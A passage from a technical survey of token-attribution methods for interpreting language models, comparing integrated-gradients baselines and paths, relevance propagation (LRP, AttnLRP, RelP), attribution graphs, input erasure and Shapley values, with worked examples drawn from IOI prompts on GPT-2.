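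IG is pointless if the two prompts differ in only one token. In Hanna and colleagues' counterfactual, only the second "John" changes, so by completeness its attribution is the entire difference $M(x) - M(x')$, which two forward passes can measure without gradients or a path.

On Greater-Than, a counterfactual baseline would mark "41" and not "17", the split that made the masks useful to PEAP there. But a program could find that split by comparing the two prompts token by token, without running GPT-2 small. IG would help only where the prompts differ in several tokens and some of those tokens don't matter. PEAP would also still need its rule that the last token gets its own span.

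On the path between "Mary" and "Dan", a counterfactual baseline keeps the other eleven embeddings intact at every step, while the zero baseline shrinks every embedding to zero together. The name's embedding also stays away from zero. If two embeddings have the same length and are perpendicular, their midpoint is still 71% as long as either. The path still isn't all real text, because the midpoint between "Mary" and "Dan" isn't a name.

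### What happens near zero

Liu and colleagues looked directly at the gradients along such a path. In their example, a Llama model predicts "liberal", apparently because of the word "Columbia". The plain gradient norm picked out "Columbia", but IG with a zero baseline gave large scores to the first tokens of the sentence instead.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues plotted each token's gradient norm at different points between the zero baseline and the full prompt. Close to the full prompt, the pattern matched the plain gradient, as it must. About 1% of the way from the baseline, the gradients were concentrated on the earliest positions and fell off roughly exponentially over the sentence, which they attribute to attention sinks. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The gradients near zero were also very large, so they dominated the average.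 Liu and colleagues conclude that the path makes explanations of language models worse and takes about 20 times as much computation.

Normalization probably explains part of this. Before each attention or MLP block, a Llama model rescales the vector at every position to a standard size. A simple function with the same property is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

At (3, 4) its value is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.128, −0.096). At (0.3, 0.4), a tenth of the way from zero to that point, the value is still 0.6, but the gradient is ten times as large because the same small change in the input turns the vector much further. As the input approaches zero, the gradient grows without limit.

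How much this matters depends on how the researcher combines the entries. Multiplying the gradient at (0.3, 0.4) by the full input (3, 4) gives 3.84 and −3.84. Their sum is correctly zero, because the output isn't changing at that point on the path, but their L2 norm is 5.4. Liu and colleagues use the norm, so their scores retain large gradients that a signed sum might cancel. Their diagnosis therefore applies most directly to IG with a zero baseline and a norm, and they illustrate it with a single example sentence.

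The signed version can fail too. Real models add a small constant before dividing to avoid dividing by zero. In the example, the output then climbs from 0 to 0.6 in a narrow region next to the baseline and barely changes afterwards. Evenly spaced steps can skip that region and miss most of the total. This might account for some of the residual that Nguyen still found after freezing the expert routing. Adding steps near zero would fix the numerical error, but the scores would then depend mostly on how the model responds to almost empty inputs.

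### Staying close to words

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers proposed three changes to the path for text. They tested them mainly on BERT and similar models that classify sentence sentiment, so the results don't directly address circuit discovery in a model like GPT-2. They still help separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a chain of points near real words. Discretized IG (DIG) builds the chain for each word separately, going from the word towards the baseline:

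1. Find the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one as an anchor. The "greedy" rule takes the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in the next step, and the "max count" rule takes the one with the most entries that need no adjustment.
3. Adjust every entry of the anchor that doesn't lie between the current word and the baseline, placing it a fraction $1/m$ of the way from the word to the baseline.
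4. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, and repeat from the anchor until there are $m$ steps.

For example, suppose the current word is at (4, 2), the baseline is zero, $m$ is 10 and the anchor is at (3, 5). The anchor's 3 stays because it lies between 4 and 0, but its 5 is outside the range from 2 to 0, so it becomes 1.8, a tenth of the way from 2 to 0. The resulting point, (3, 1.8), isn't a word, though it may be closer to one than points on the straight line are. On DistilBERT, DIG reduced the average distance to the nearest word by about a third.

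An integral along this path satisfies completeness, but DIG approximates it with long jumps between points. Increasing $m$ makes the error larger because it lengthens the path without adding points between the existing ones. Sanyal and Ren reduce the error by inserting midpoints between neighbouring points. Three rounds of this cut the average error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the midpoints are again not words, and the token ranking did slightly worse in a deletion test. Sinha Roy and Kundu later measured a median error of 33% for DIG with the same type of model and dataset, so the lower figures may not be reliable.

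DIG beat IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, but it isn't clear that using nearby words as anchors was the reason. Sanyal and Ren got most of the same improvement on IMDB film reviews when they chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. DIG also picks anchors for each word independently, so the words at any one step may not form a sensible sentence. Niwarthana and colleagues also raise this objection.

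Enguehard's sequential IG (SIG) deals with that objection by moving one word at a time. To score "Mary", it replaces only "Mary" with the baseline token and integrates along the straight line back to the real word, while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. It then starts again for the next word. The entries for each word add up to

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

where $F$ is the model's output and $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the sentence with word $i$ replaced. (SIG then divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't affect their ranking.)

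This equation undermines the case for SIG as a path method. The right-hand side is the effect of replacing one word, which two forward passes measure exactly. For a fourteen-token prompt with 50 steps per token, SIG needs 700 forward and backward passes to approximate what fifteen forward passes would give. Enguehard reports that running SIG on 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT took about five days. Like removing tokens one at a time, SIG can miss words that provide redundant evidence.

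SIG's scores also don't add up to the total change for the whole sentence. Niwarthana and colleagues show that scores of this kind generally do so only if the inputs don't interact. In their model, SIG's discrepancy was 0.39 with 10 steps and 0.38 with 50, while ordinary IG's fell from 0.052 to 0.011. More steps can't fix this, because SIG's separate lines don't form a single path.

Uniform discretized IG (UDIG), from Sinha Roy and Kundu, combines the straight line with DIG's anchors. It places evenly spaced points on the line, finds a word near each one, and adjusts the entries as DIG does. This keeps the path close to the line. Completeness holds for the integral, but the median error in practice was still 15–31%, compared with 30–110% for DIG. With 30 steps each, DIG takes twice as long as IG, and UDIG takes six times as long as IG. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that UDIG with 10 steps beat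 IG with 60, which takes the same time.

Unfortunately, the UDIG comparison changed both the baseline and the path. UDIG started from mask tokens, while the reported IG figures on SST2, a set of film-review sentences, match those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. Enguehard had already tested the other methods with both baselines. The table shows how much the probability of the predicted class drops for DistilBERT on SST2 after removing the highest-scoring 20% of tokens. Larger drops are better.

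| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| DIG | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| SIG | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| UDIG | Not reported | 0.389 |

Switching to mask tokens helped IG far more than switching to DIG's path did. DIG beats IG with padding but loses to it with masks. UDIG also falls short of IG with masks, though its figure comes from a separate experiment on the same model type, dataset and measure. So there is little evidence that paths that stay near real words improve on a straight line once the baseline is sensible. Bau Lab's course notes rate UDIG above IG for accuracy, which looks too generous. Input × gradient, which has no baseline, scored 0.112 in both of Enguehard's runs, which suggests the test itself hadn't changed.

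SIG does best in both columns, but the comparison favours it because the test measures the effect of removing tokens, and SIG's score is the effect of replacing one.

### Paths that depend on the model or the data

Guided IG, a 2021 method for images, adapts the path to the model. At each step, it moves the inputs whose gradients are currently smallest, which postpones movement in directions where the output is changing steeply. The path is still continuous from baseline to input, so completeness holds, but linearity fails because each target metric produces its own path. For IOI, a researcher would have to run it directly on the logit difference, since subtracting the scores for "John" from the scores for "Mary" could give a different answer. The steps must also run in sequence, while IG can compute its gradients in parallel.

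In the genotype study, Guided IG improved only slightly on IG, lowering the area under the deletion curve from 0.48 to 0.46 (lower is better). In a language model, the method could also move the 768 entries of one embedding at different times. Halfway along the path, the embedding for "Mary" might have some entries from the real word and the rest from the baseline. That mixture seems no more like a word's embedding than a scaled-down "Mary" does.

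Niwarthana and colleagues use the training data to choose the path instead. They connect each person in the training set to the five most similar others, then find the shortest route through this network from a healthy person to the patient. They apply IG along each link, and because the links join end to end, the scores satisfy completeness, with a discrepancy of only 0.008 at 50 steps. The deletion area fell to 0.39, which matched the best Shapley-based method. When they planted known causes in simulated data, their method recovered them better than straight-line IG if the causes interacted, and about equally well if they didn't. We would expect this if the errors came from the straight path straying from the data.

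The points between neighbours are still artificial, and the approach needs close neighbours. Ordinary prompts rarely have them, since few texts differ by only a word or two. IOI prompts do, because researchers generate them from templates. A path could go from "Dan and David" to "Mary and David" and then to the original names, with a grammatical prompt at the end of each step. But if each step changes a single token, that token's credit for the step is again the difference between two model outputs, so the gradients are unnecessary.

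Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replace points on the path with probability distributions. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts from a broad distribution over possible inputs and gradually narrows it around the actual one. At each stage it explains the average output,

$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\theta}\big[M(z)\big]$$

where $\theta$ describes the distribution $q_\theta$. For images, $\theta$ contains a mean and a variance for every pixel value, and a pixel's score adds up the contributions from changes in both. Completeness survives in a modified form: the scores sum to the change in the average output. If the final distribution still has some width, that total can differ from the output on the actual input.

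The averaging reduces the influence of any one unusual region on the path. Murphy and Shrestha demonstrated this with a function of two variables that has a single bump. They moved the bump around while explaining a fixed, distant point. IG's scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline, while Reveal-IG's changed less. On 1,000 images and two classifiers, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure they report, with the largest gains on those that depend on the sign of the scores. It used 50 steps with 10 samples each, ten times as many evaluations as IG with the same number of steps.

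The paper doesn't test the method on text, and its version for images wouldn't carry over well, because adding random noise to an embedding doesn't produce another word. The version for tables is more promising. It samples values that occur in the data and gradually makes the actual value more likely. For a prompt, this would mean drawing real tokens at each position and making "Mary" steadily more likely. Every sample would consist of real words, but drawing each position independently would produce mostly ungrammatical strings.

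### A baseline learned in training

All of these paths use a model that is already trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' report on Steerling-8B, argues for changing the training instead. It says a test of a token's importance is valid only if it uses the kinds of input covered in training. Zero vectors and random tokens fail this requirement in an ordinary language model, so the measured effect partly reflects how the model extrapolates.

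Steerling-8B is a masked-diffusion model. For each training text, the procedure picks a noise level between 0 and 1, masks each token with that probability, and trains the model to restore the masked tokens. Training inputs therefore range from complete texts to fully masked ones. Replacing "Mary" with the mask token, or masking the whole prompt, gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. Autoregressive models such as GPT-2 and Llama are trained only to predict the next token from unmasked text, so they have no comparable baseline.

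*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies IG to this type of model, using as its baseline the internal activations the model produces when the prompt is masked and the text generated so far stays in place. The scores then add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. A negative score means the token works against the output being explained.

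The argument for a learned baseline is convincing for the endpoints and for removing tokens outright, but it doesn't apply to the straight line between the endpoints. Steerling-8B was trained on the embeddings of "Mary" and the mask, but never on an embedding halfway between the two. For token attribution, the Guide Labs report defines a token's importance as the change in the output when the mask replaces it, which involves no path.

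Fine-tuning an autoregressive model with masked tokens could give it a similar baseline, and the report cites earlier work that did this. But this would be unsuitable for circuit discovery, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The researcher would be explaining a modified GPT-2 small, whose circuit may differ from the original's. The only baselines the original model has learned to process are other pieces of real text.

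## Relevance propagation and linearised models

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs the model only on the real prompt, so it needs no path through artificial embeddings. It starts with the target metric at the output and works backwards, without changing the forward pass. At each step, LRP divides a neuron's share of the metric, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed into that neuron, until every token has a share. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to score image pixels, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the importance of attention heads.

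LRP is designed for conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total. Conservation is stricter than completeness, which constrains only the total over the inputs.

### Dividing up a linear layer

Suppose a layer has inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ and computes two outputs:

$$z_1 = 3x_1 - 2x_2 = 6 - 2 = 4, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + 4x_2 = 2 + 4 = 6$$

Suppose also that LRP has given the first output a relevance of 8 and the second a relevance of 3. It then divides each output's relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions to that output.

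| Input | Share of the 8 | Share of the 3 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6/4 × 8 = 12 | 2/6 × 3 = 1 | 13 |
| $x_2$ | −2/4 × 8 = −4 | 4/6 × 3 = 2 | −2 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 11 |

In general, with $w_{ij}$ as the weight from input $i$ to output $j$,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. If the contributions to the first output were 6 and −5.9, they would sum to 0.1, and without $\varepsilon$ the relevance of 8 would split into 480 and −472. If the layer adds a bias (a constant that doesn't depend on the input), the bias also receives a share of the relevance, which never reaches the tokens.

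Dividing an input's relevance by its value gives a propagation coefficient, here 6.5 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. In a purely linear network with $\varepsilon = 0$, this coefficient is the gradient, so LRP equals input × gradient. The two methods differ only in how they treat the nonlinear parts.

The simplest nonlinear part is an activation function such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses in its MLPs. An input of 1 gives an output of 0.84, but the slope there is 1.08, so input × gradient would turn 0.84 units of relevance into 1.08. LRP's identity rule passes the 0.84 back unchanged, which is equivalent to replacing the slope at the input with the slope of the line from the origin to that point on the curve.

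### Comparing with a reference activation

DeepLIFT, a 2017 method, draws the line from a reference activation instead of zero. It runs the model on a reference input and the actual input, and records how much each neuron changes between them. A neuron's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input.

The difference matters for saturation. In the earlier example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the ReLU outputs 0 when $x = 2$. The final output of 1 comes entirely from the bias, so the LRP rule gives $x$ a relevance of 0, the same wrong answer as the gradient. With a DeepLIFT reference of 0, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 in $x$ gives the correct score of 1.

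DeepLIFT therefore handles saturation with two forward passes, but it needs a reference input, which raises the problem of choosing a baseline for text. Most recent work on transformers has built on LRP instead.

### Where input × gradient loses count

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found that two parts of a transformer, normalization and attention, break conservation when the score is input × gradient.

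Normalization destroys nearly all of the relevance. The earlier toy version was $x_1 / \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, which is 0.6 at (3, 4) with gradient (0.128, −0.096). The input × gradient scores are 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0 instead of 0.6. This happens because stretching the whole input doesn't change the output. For LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, Ali and colleagues derive

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\,\sum_j R(y_j)$$

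where $\varepsilon$ is now the small constant that the model itself adds to the variance. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, only 0.001% of the relevance survives. Residual connections carry relevance around most of these steps, but nothing bypasses the normalization just before GPT-2's unembedding. The input × gradient scores across the final residual stream therefore sum to almost zero on any prompt, however confident the model is.

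Attention can have the opposite problem, with the gradient counting some contributions more than once. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with values 1 and −1, and their attention scores before the softmax are also 1 and −1. The softmax gives weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the head outputs 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762. Raising the first token's input increases both its value and its attention weight, and the gradient includes both effects. The input × gradient scores are 1.091 for the first token, 0.091 for the second and 0.420 for the query token. They sum to 1.602, more than twice the output.

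Ali and colleagues repair both normalization and attention by treating part of each computation as constant during the backward pass. For normalization, they hold the rescaling factor constant. In the toy version, the length stays at 5, so the scores become 3/5 = 0.6 and 0, which add up to the correct total. For attention, they hold the attention weights constant. The two attended tokens then score 0.881 and −0.119, which sum to 0.762, and the querying token scores 0.

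In code, this takes one "detach" call in each place, so the software doesn't compute gradients through that quantity. Running ordinary input × gradient on the altered model then gives the LRP scores with no extra computation.

The normalization repair produced most of the improvement in their tests. On SST-2 film reviews, they started from blanks and added words in order of importance, measuring how quickly the correct class became probable. Input × gradient scored 0.847. Freezing attention alone raised this to 0.855, freezing normalization alone to 0.907, and freezing both to 0.908. On IMDB reviews, freezing attention alone slightly worsened the score.

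### AttnLRP

Giving the querying token no relevance at all is a strong assumption, since the query helps decide where the head looks. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights as well. A head's output is a product of attention weights $A$ and values $V$, and AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each:

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

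Here $j$ is the querying position, $i$ the attended position, $p$ an entry of the output vector and $O$ the output (the stabilizing constant is left out). The weights' half then has to pass through the softmax, for which the rule is

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i\sum_k R_{s_k}\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is a score before the softmax and $s_i$ the weight after it. What comes out goes half to the query and half to the keys, because each score is a product of the two.

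In the example, the two values receive relevance of 0.440 and −0.060, and the two attention weights receive the same amounts. The softmax rule turns the weights' share into 0.105 for each score. Half of the two scores' total goes to the querying token and a quarter to each attended token. The table compares these results with those of the other two treatments.

| Treatment | First token | Second token | Querying token | Absorbed | Total |
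|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 1.091 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 0 | 1.602 |
| Attention frozen | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0 | 0.762 |
| AttnLRP | 0.493 | −0.007 | 0.105 | 0.171 | 0.762 |

The 0.171 is missing from the tokens because the softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance among its inputs. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ options even when all its inputs are zero, much as a layer with a bias gives a nonzero output for zero input. They attribute the missing relevance to this hidden bias. They also report that most earlier attempts to force exact conservation here could make the scores numerically unstable.

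Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, show that the softmax rule is the same as input × gradient for the softmax layer, so it saturates in the same way. If a head puts almost all its attention on one token, the rule passes on almost no relevance, and about half of the head's relevance is lost to the hidden bias.

Which treatment works better seems to depend on the model. Arras and colleagues explained the logit difference between singular and plural verbs and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2 small, it was in 74% of sentences with attention frozen and 71% with AttnLRP. In Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 69% and 88%. Input × gradient managed 26% and 37%, where random scores would get 28% and 24%. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the model families differ.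 (The test also assumes that the model relies on the subject, which is reasonable for grammar but still an assumption.)

AttnLRP works with the kind of metric used in circuit discovery. For example, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the logit difference between two candidate tokens to study why language models fail on realistic benchmarks.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, bring LRP into circuit discovery. Relevance patching keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with LRP's propagation coefficient $\rho$:

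$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{RelP}} = \delta \cdot \rho$$

As before, $\delta$ is the difference between the counterfactual activation and the original one. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. For GPT-2, it freezes the normalization factor, applies the identity rule to activation functions and leaves linear layers unchanged. Qwen2 and Gemma 2 also multiply two signals inside each MLP, and the method applies the half-and-half rule to those products. Attention keeps its ordinary gradient in all of these models.

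The normalization example shows why this can help. Replacing (3, 4) with (5, 0) raises the output from 0.6 to 1, a change of 0.4. The gradient predicts a change of 0.64. Freezing the length at 5 predicts exactly 0.4, because both vectors have length 5. The frozen estimate would also be wrong if the replacement were much longer or shorter. However, a swap between two similar prompts may not change the length of the residual stream much.

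To test RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched the activations of eight models on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, where the counterfactual swaps the two names. They then computed how well the estimates from attribution patching and from RelP correlate with the true effects. Each cell gives the two correlations in that order.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
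| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and activation type. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where the gradient was already very accurate. The residual stream column matters most for token scores because the residual stream starts out as the embeddings. However, the figures cover more than the embeddings, and correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size. The Qwen2-7B results suggest that the approximation may get worse in larger models, but one model is weak evidence for a trend.

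Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with integrated gradients (IG) on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits were about equally faithful, but IG needed ten integration steps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. RelP beat ten-step IG in almost every setting, and about 200 MLP neurons were enough for a nearly perfect circuit. Some studies needed hundreds of steps for token scores, so IG might match RelP if it used more steps, but this would take much more computation.

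The two studies use "RelP" for different procedures. Arora and colleagues freeze the attention weights, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't. Anyone who reports RelP scores should therefore say which parts of the model they froze.

High agreement with patching on IOI doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking elsewhere. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran RelP and an IG-based method on six tasks and five models. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Of all the components in either method's circuit for a task, just 23% were in both. The IG-based method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%. Both methods estimate the effects of the same patches, so at least one must often be inaccurate.

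### Attribution graphs

LRP's rules make a nonlinear model behave like a linear one during the backward pass. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* builds a replacement model for the same purpose. The main obstacle is the MLPs, so the researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate them. This is a separate network with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. Each one reads from the residual stream in one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

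For a given prompt, the researchers then:

1. Run the original model and store its attention weights and normalization factors.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs, holding those stored values fixed.
3. Add the transcoder's reconstruction errors back in as constants, called error nodes, so that the output matches the original model's.

What remains between one feature and the next is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The input to a feature $t$, before its activation function, is

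$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $b_t$ is a constant, $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature, embedding or error node, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$. The weight of the edge is $a_s w_{s \to t}$. If a feature's input is 5, the graph might show that 3 came from the embedding of "Mary", 1.5 from an earlier feature and 0.5 from an error node. The gradient is the same everywhere on a linear function, so these edge weights are exact.

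They are exact only for the replacement model on that prompt, and only for direct effects. Features still switch on and off nonlinearly, and a different name in the prompt would produce different attention weights. A large error node also means that part of the computation is unexplained. These graphs are useful for token attribution because their nodes include the input tokens. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* computes the tokens' direct effects on every active feature and on the output logits.

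### Why the head looked there

With attention frozen, relevance propagation can show what a head moved, given where it attended, but not why it attended there. On IOI, the S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend by changing their queries, and no relevance can flow back through a query when attention is frozen. The second "John" may therefore get very little relevance, even though replacing it would remove the repetition that the task depends on.

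A mask built from such scores could easily leave out the second "John". The version of RelP that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested avoids this because it still computes gradients through attention. The frozen version is probably safer for subject-verb agreement, where a head mostly needs to carry the subject's number to the end of the prompt.

Anthropic later added the missing explanation to its graphs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through pairs of features. This is possible because an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and each of those is a sum of contributions from features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term per pair:

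$$q \cdot k = \sum_a \sum_b (W_Q u_a) \cdot (W_K v_b)$$

Here $u_a$ is what feature $a$ contributes at the querying position, $v_b$ is what feature $b$ contributes at the attended position, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. On IOI, a feature for "John has appeared twice" at the final "to" might pair with a feature for "this is John" at the earlier name and produce a strongly negative term. These terms account for the score before the softmax, but the final attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

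Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on attention in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, looks for low-dimensional signals in the residual stream that cause a head to attend from one token to another, then traces those signals back to the components that produced them. It needs one forward pass and no replacement model.

### How much depends on the way the model is written

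Achtibat and colleagues derive their LRP rules by approximating each operation with a linear function around a reference point. The theory does not specify this point, and choosing the actual input gives input × gradient again, despite LRP's reputation for being more principled than the gradient.

LRP also fails the implementation invariance axiom. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows this for AttnLRP with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. A program can compute this product in two ways, and the half-and-half rule assigns the numbers different relevance in each.

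| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both rows conserve relevance exactly, so we can't use conservation to decide which is right. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 8 to each number in both cases.

You and colleagues then built two image classifiers with the same weights and outputs, which differed only in the order of their matrix multiplications. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79. The experiment needed attention without a softmax, because a softmax between the two multiplications prevents reordering them. Ordinary transformers use a softmax, so they can't have this exact problem, but rewriting them in other ways might change the scores.

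Implementation invariance evidently doesn't make attribution scores accurate. IG passed the invariance test, but in a more practical test its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel. The correlation for AttnLRP was close to zero.

In a BERT model that classified SST film reviews, freezing the attention weights gave scores that correlated at 0.52 with the effect of masking each word, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. You et al. trace much of the difference to the softmax rule, especially in the middle and later layers. On longer IMDB reviews, the two methods were nearly tied, at 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing attention may suit sentiment classification because the words themselves carry most of the evidence, whereas IOI depends on which word a head selects. Masking one word at a time is also an imperfect standard when words are redundant.

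Some dependence on implementation is acceptable because a circuit describes an implementation. The order in which a program multiplies three numbers is a trivial part of the model's computation, but the route through a query is a real part of the mechanism. A researcher who wants an LRP score for PEAP's mask therefore has to decide, before knowing the circuit, whether relevance may flow through the attention weights. Computing the scores both ways takes one extra backward pass per prompt. A token that enters the mask only when the attention weights are not frozen probably affects those weights.

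## Removing tokens and Shapley values

The most direct way to measure a token's contribution is to remove it and run the model again. This method, called input erasure, requires one extra run per token. Gradients, integrated gradients (IG) and relevance propagation instead infer the effect of a change from slopes or propagation rules. The erasure score is exact for the change the researcher made, but it depends on what replaces the token and which other tokens remain.

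### Deleting, masking and replacing

Deleting "Mary" turns the prompt into "When and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The twelve later tokens move one place left, so GPT-2 small adds a different position vector to each. The measured change includes any effect of that shift.

Masking puts a filler embedding where "Mary" was, so the other tokens keep their positions. The filler can be a zero vector, a mask token or an average embedding, which have the same drawbacks here as they do as IG baselines. One can instead leave the embedding alone and stop later positions from attending to it. Replacing swaps "Mary" for a different word, such as "Dan". Haklay and colleagues were masking one token at a time when they tried patching each token's embedding with an average.

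### Tokens that depend on each other

Removing one token at a time can mislead when tokens interact. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a token is present and 0 if it is absent. The function $x_1x_2$ is 1 only if both tokens are present, and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ is 1 if either is. Both functions are 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ under four methods.

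| Function | Input × gradient | Single removal | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ (both needed) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ (either suffices) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

For $x_1x_2$, removing either token drops the output from 1 to 0, so each token scores 1 and the scores add up to 2. For $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, removing either token changes nothing, so the scores add up to 0. The gradients at (1, 1) give the same scores. IG averages each token's gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). That gradient is $\alpha$ for the product and $1 - \alpha$ for the other function, and both average ½. The Shapley value averages each token's effect over the orders in which the tokens can be added. In the product, the second token added raises the output from 0 to 1, and in the other function the first one does. Each token is first in half of the orders,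 so it scores ½ for both functions.

A name that occurs twice can behave like the second function. In "Mary won the race. The crowd cheered for Mary. The winner's name was", a model can copy the answer from either mention. Deleting one has little effect, so both may score close to zero, and a mask built from those scores would leave out both mentions of the answer. The two mentions of "John" in the IOI prompt are more like the product, because deleting either one removes the repetition.

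IG and Shapley values give the same scores for both functions, so unlike single removal, they can't show whether the output requires both tokens or either one is enough. They can also miss tokens that single removal detects. In "It is not true that the film is not good", deleting either "not" reverses the meaning, but deleting both restores it. The function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ has this pattern. It equals 0 at both the baseline and the input, so IG and Shapley values give each negation 0, while single removal gives each −1. A zero from IG or Shapley values isn't enough reason to drop a token when building a mask.

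### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the $N$ tokens. For any subset $S$ of them, $v(S)$ is the metric when only those tokens are present, minus the metric when none are. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{r}\big[v(B_r \cup \{i\}) - v(B_r)\big]$$

Here $r$ runs over all $N!$ orders in which the tokens can be added, and $B_r$ is the set of tokens added before $i$. The bracketed term is the change from adding token $i$ to $B_r$. Single removal uses only the orders in which $i$ is added last, which are 1/14 of all orders in a fourteen-token prompt.

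*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the text and image tokens of vision-language models, lists the four axioms that single them out:

- Efficiency: another name for completeness.
- Symmetry: two tokens that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
- Linearity: the same requirement as for IG.
- Dummy: a token that never makes a difference gets zero, as in sensitivity (b).

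Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all four axioms. The proof has none of the gaps that Lundstrom and colleagues found in the original argument for IG, but the result applies only to a fixed $v$. Deleting tokens gives a different $v$ from masking them, and different Shapley values.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of the $N$ tokens to measure the metric, for a total of $2^N$ runs. That is 16,384 runs for 14 tokens, fewer than the 593,000 it would take to patch every edge for a single IOI prompt, but more than a billion for 30 tokens.

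Sampling makes Shapley values practical for longer prompts. One approach adds the tokens one by one in a random order, records how much each changes the metric, and averages each token's changes over many orders. A hundred orders for fourteen tokens take about 1,300 runs. Even after one order, the scores sum to the total change in the metric, because the changes along every order do.

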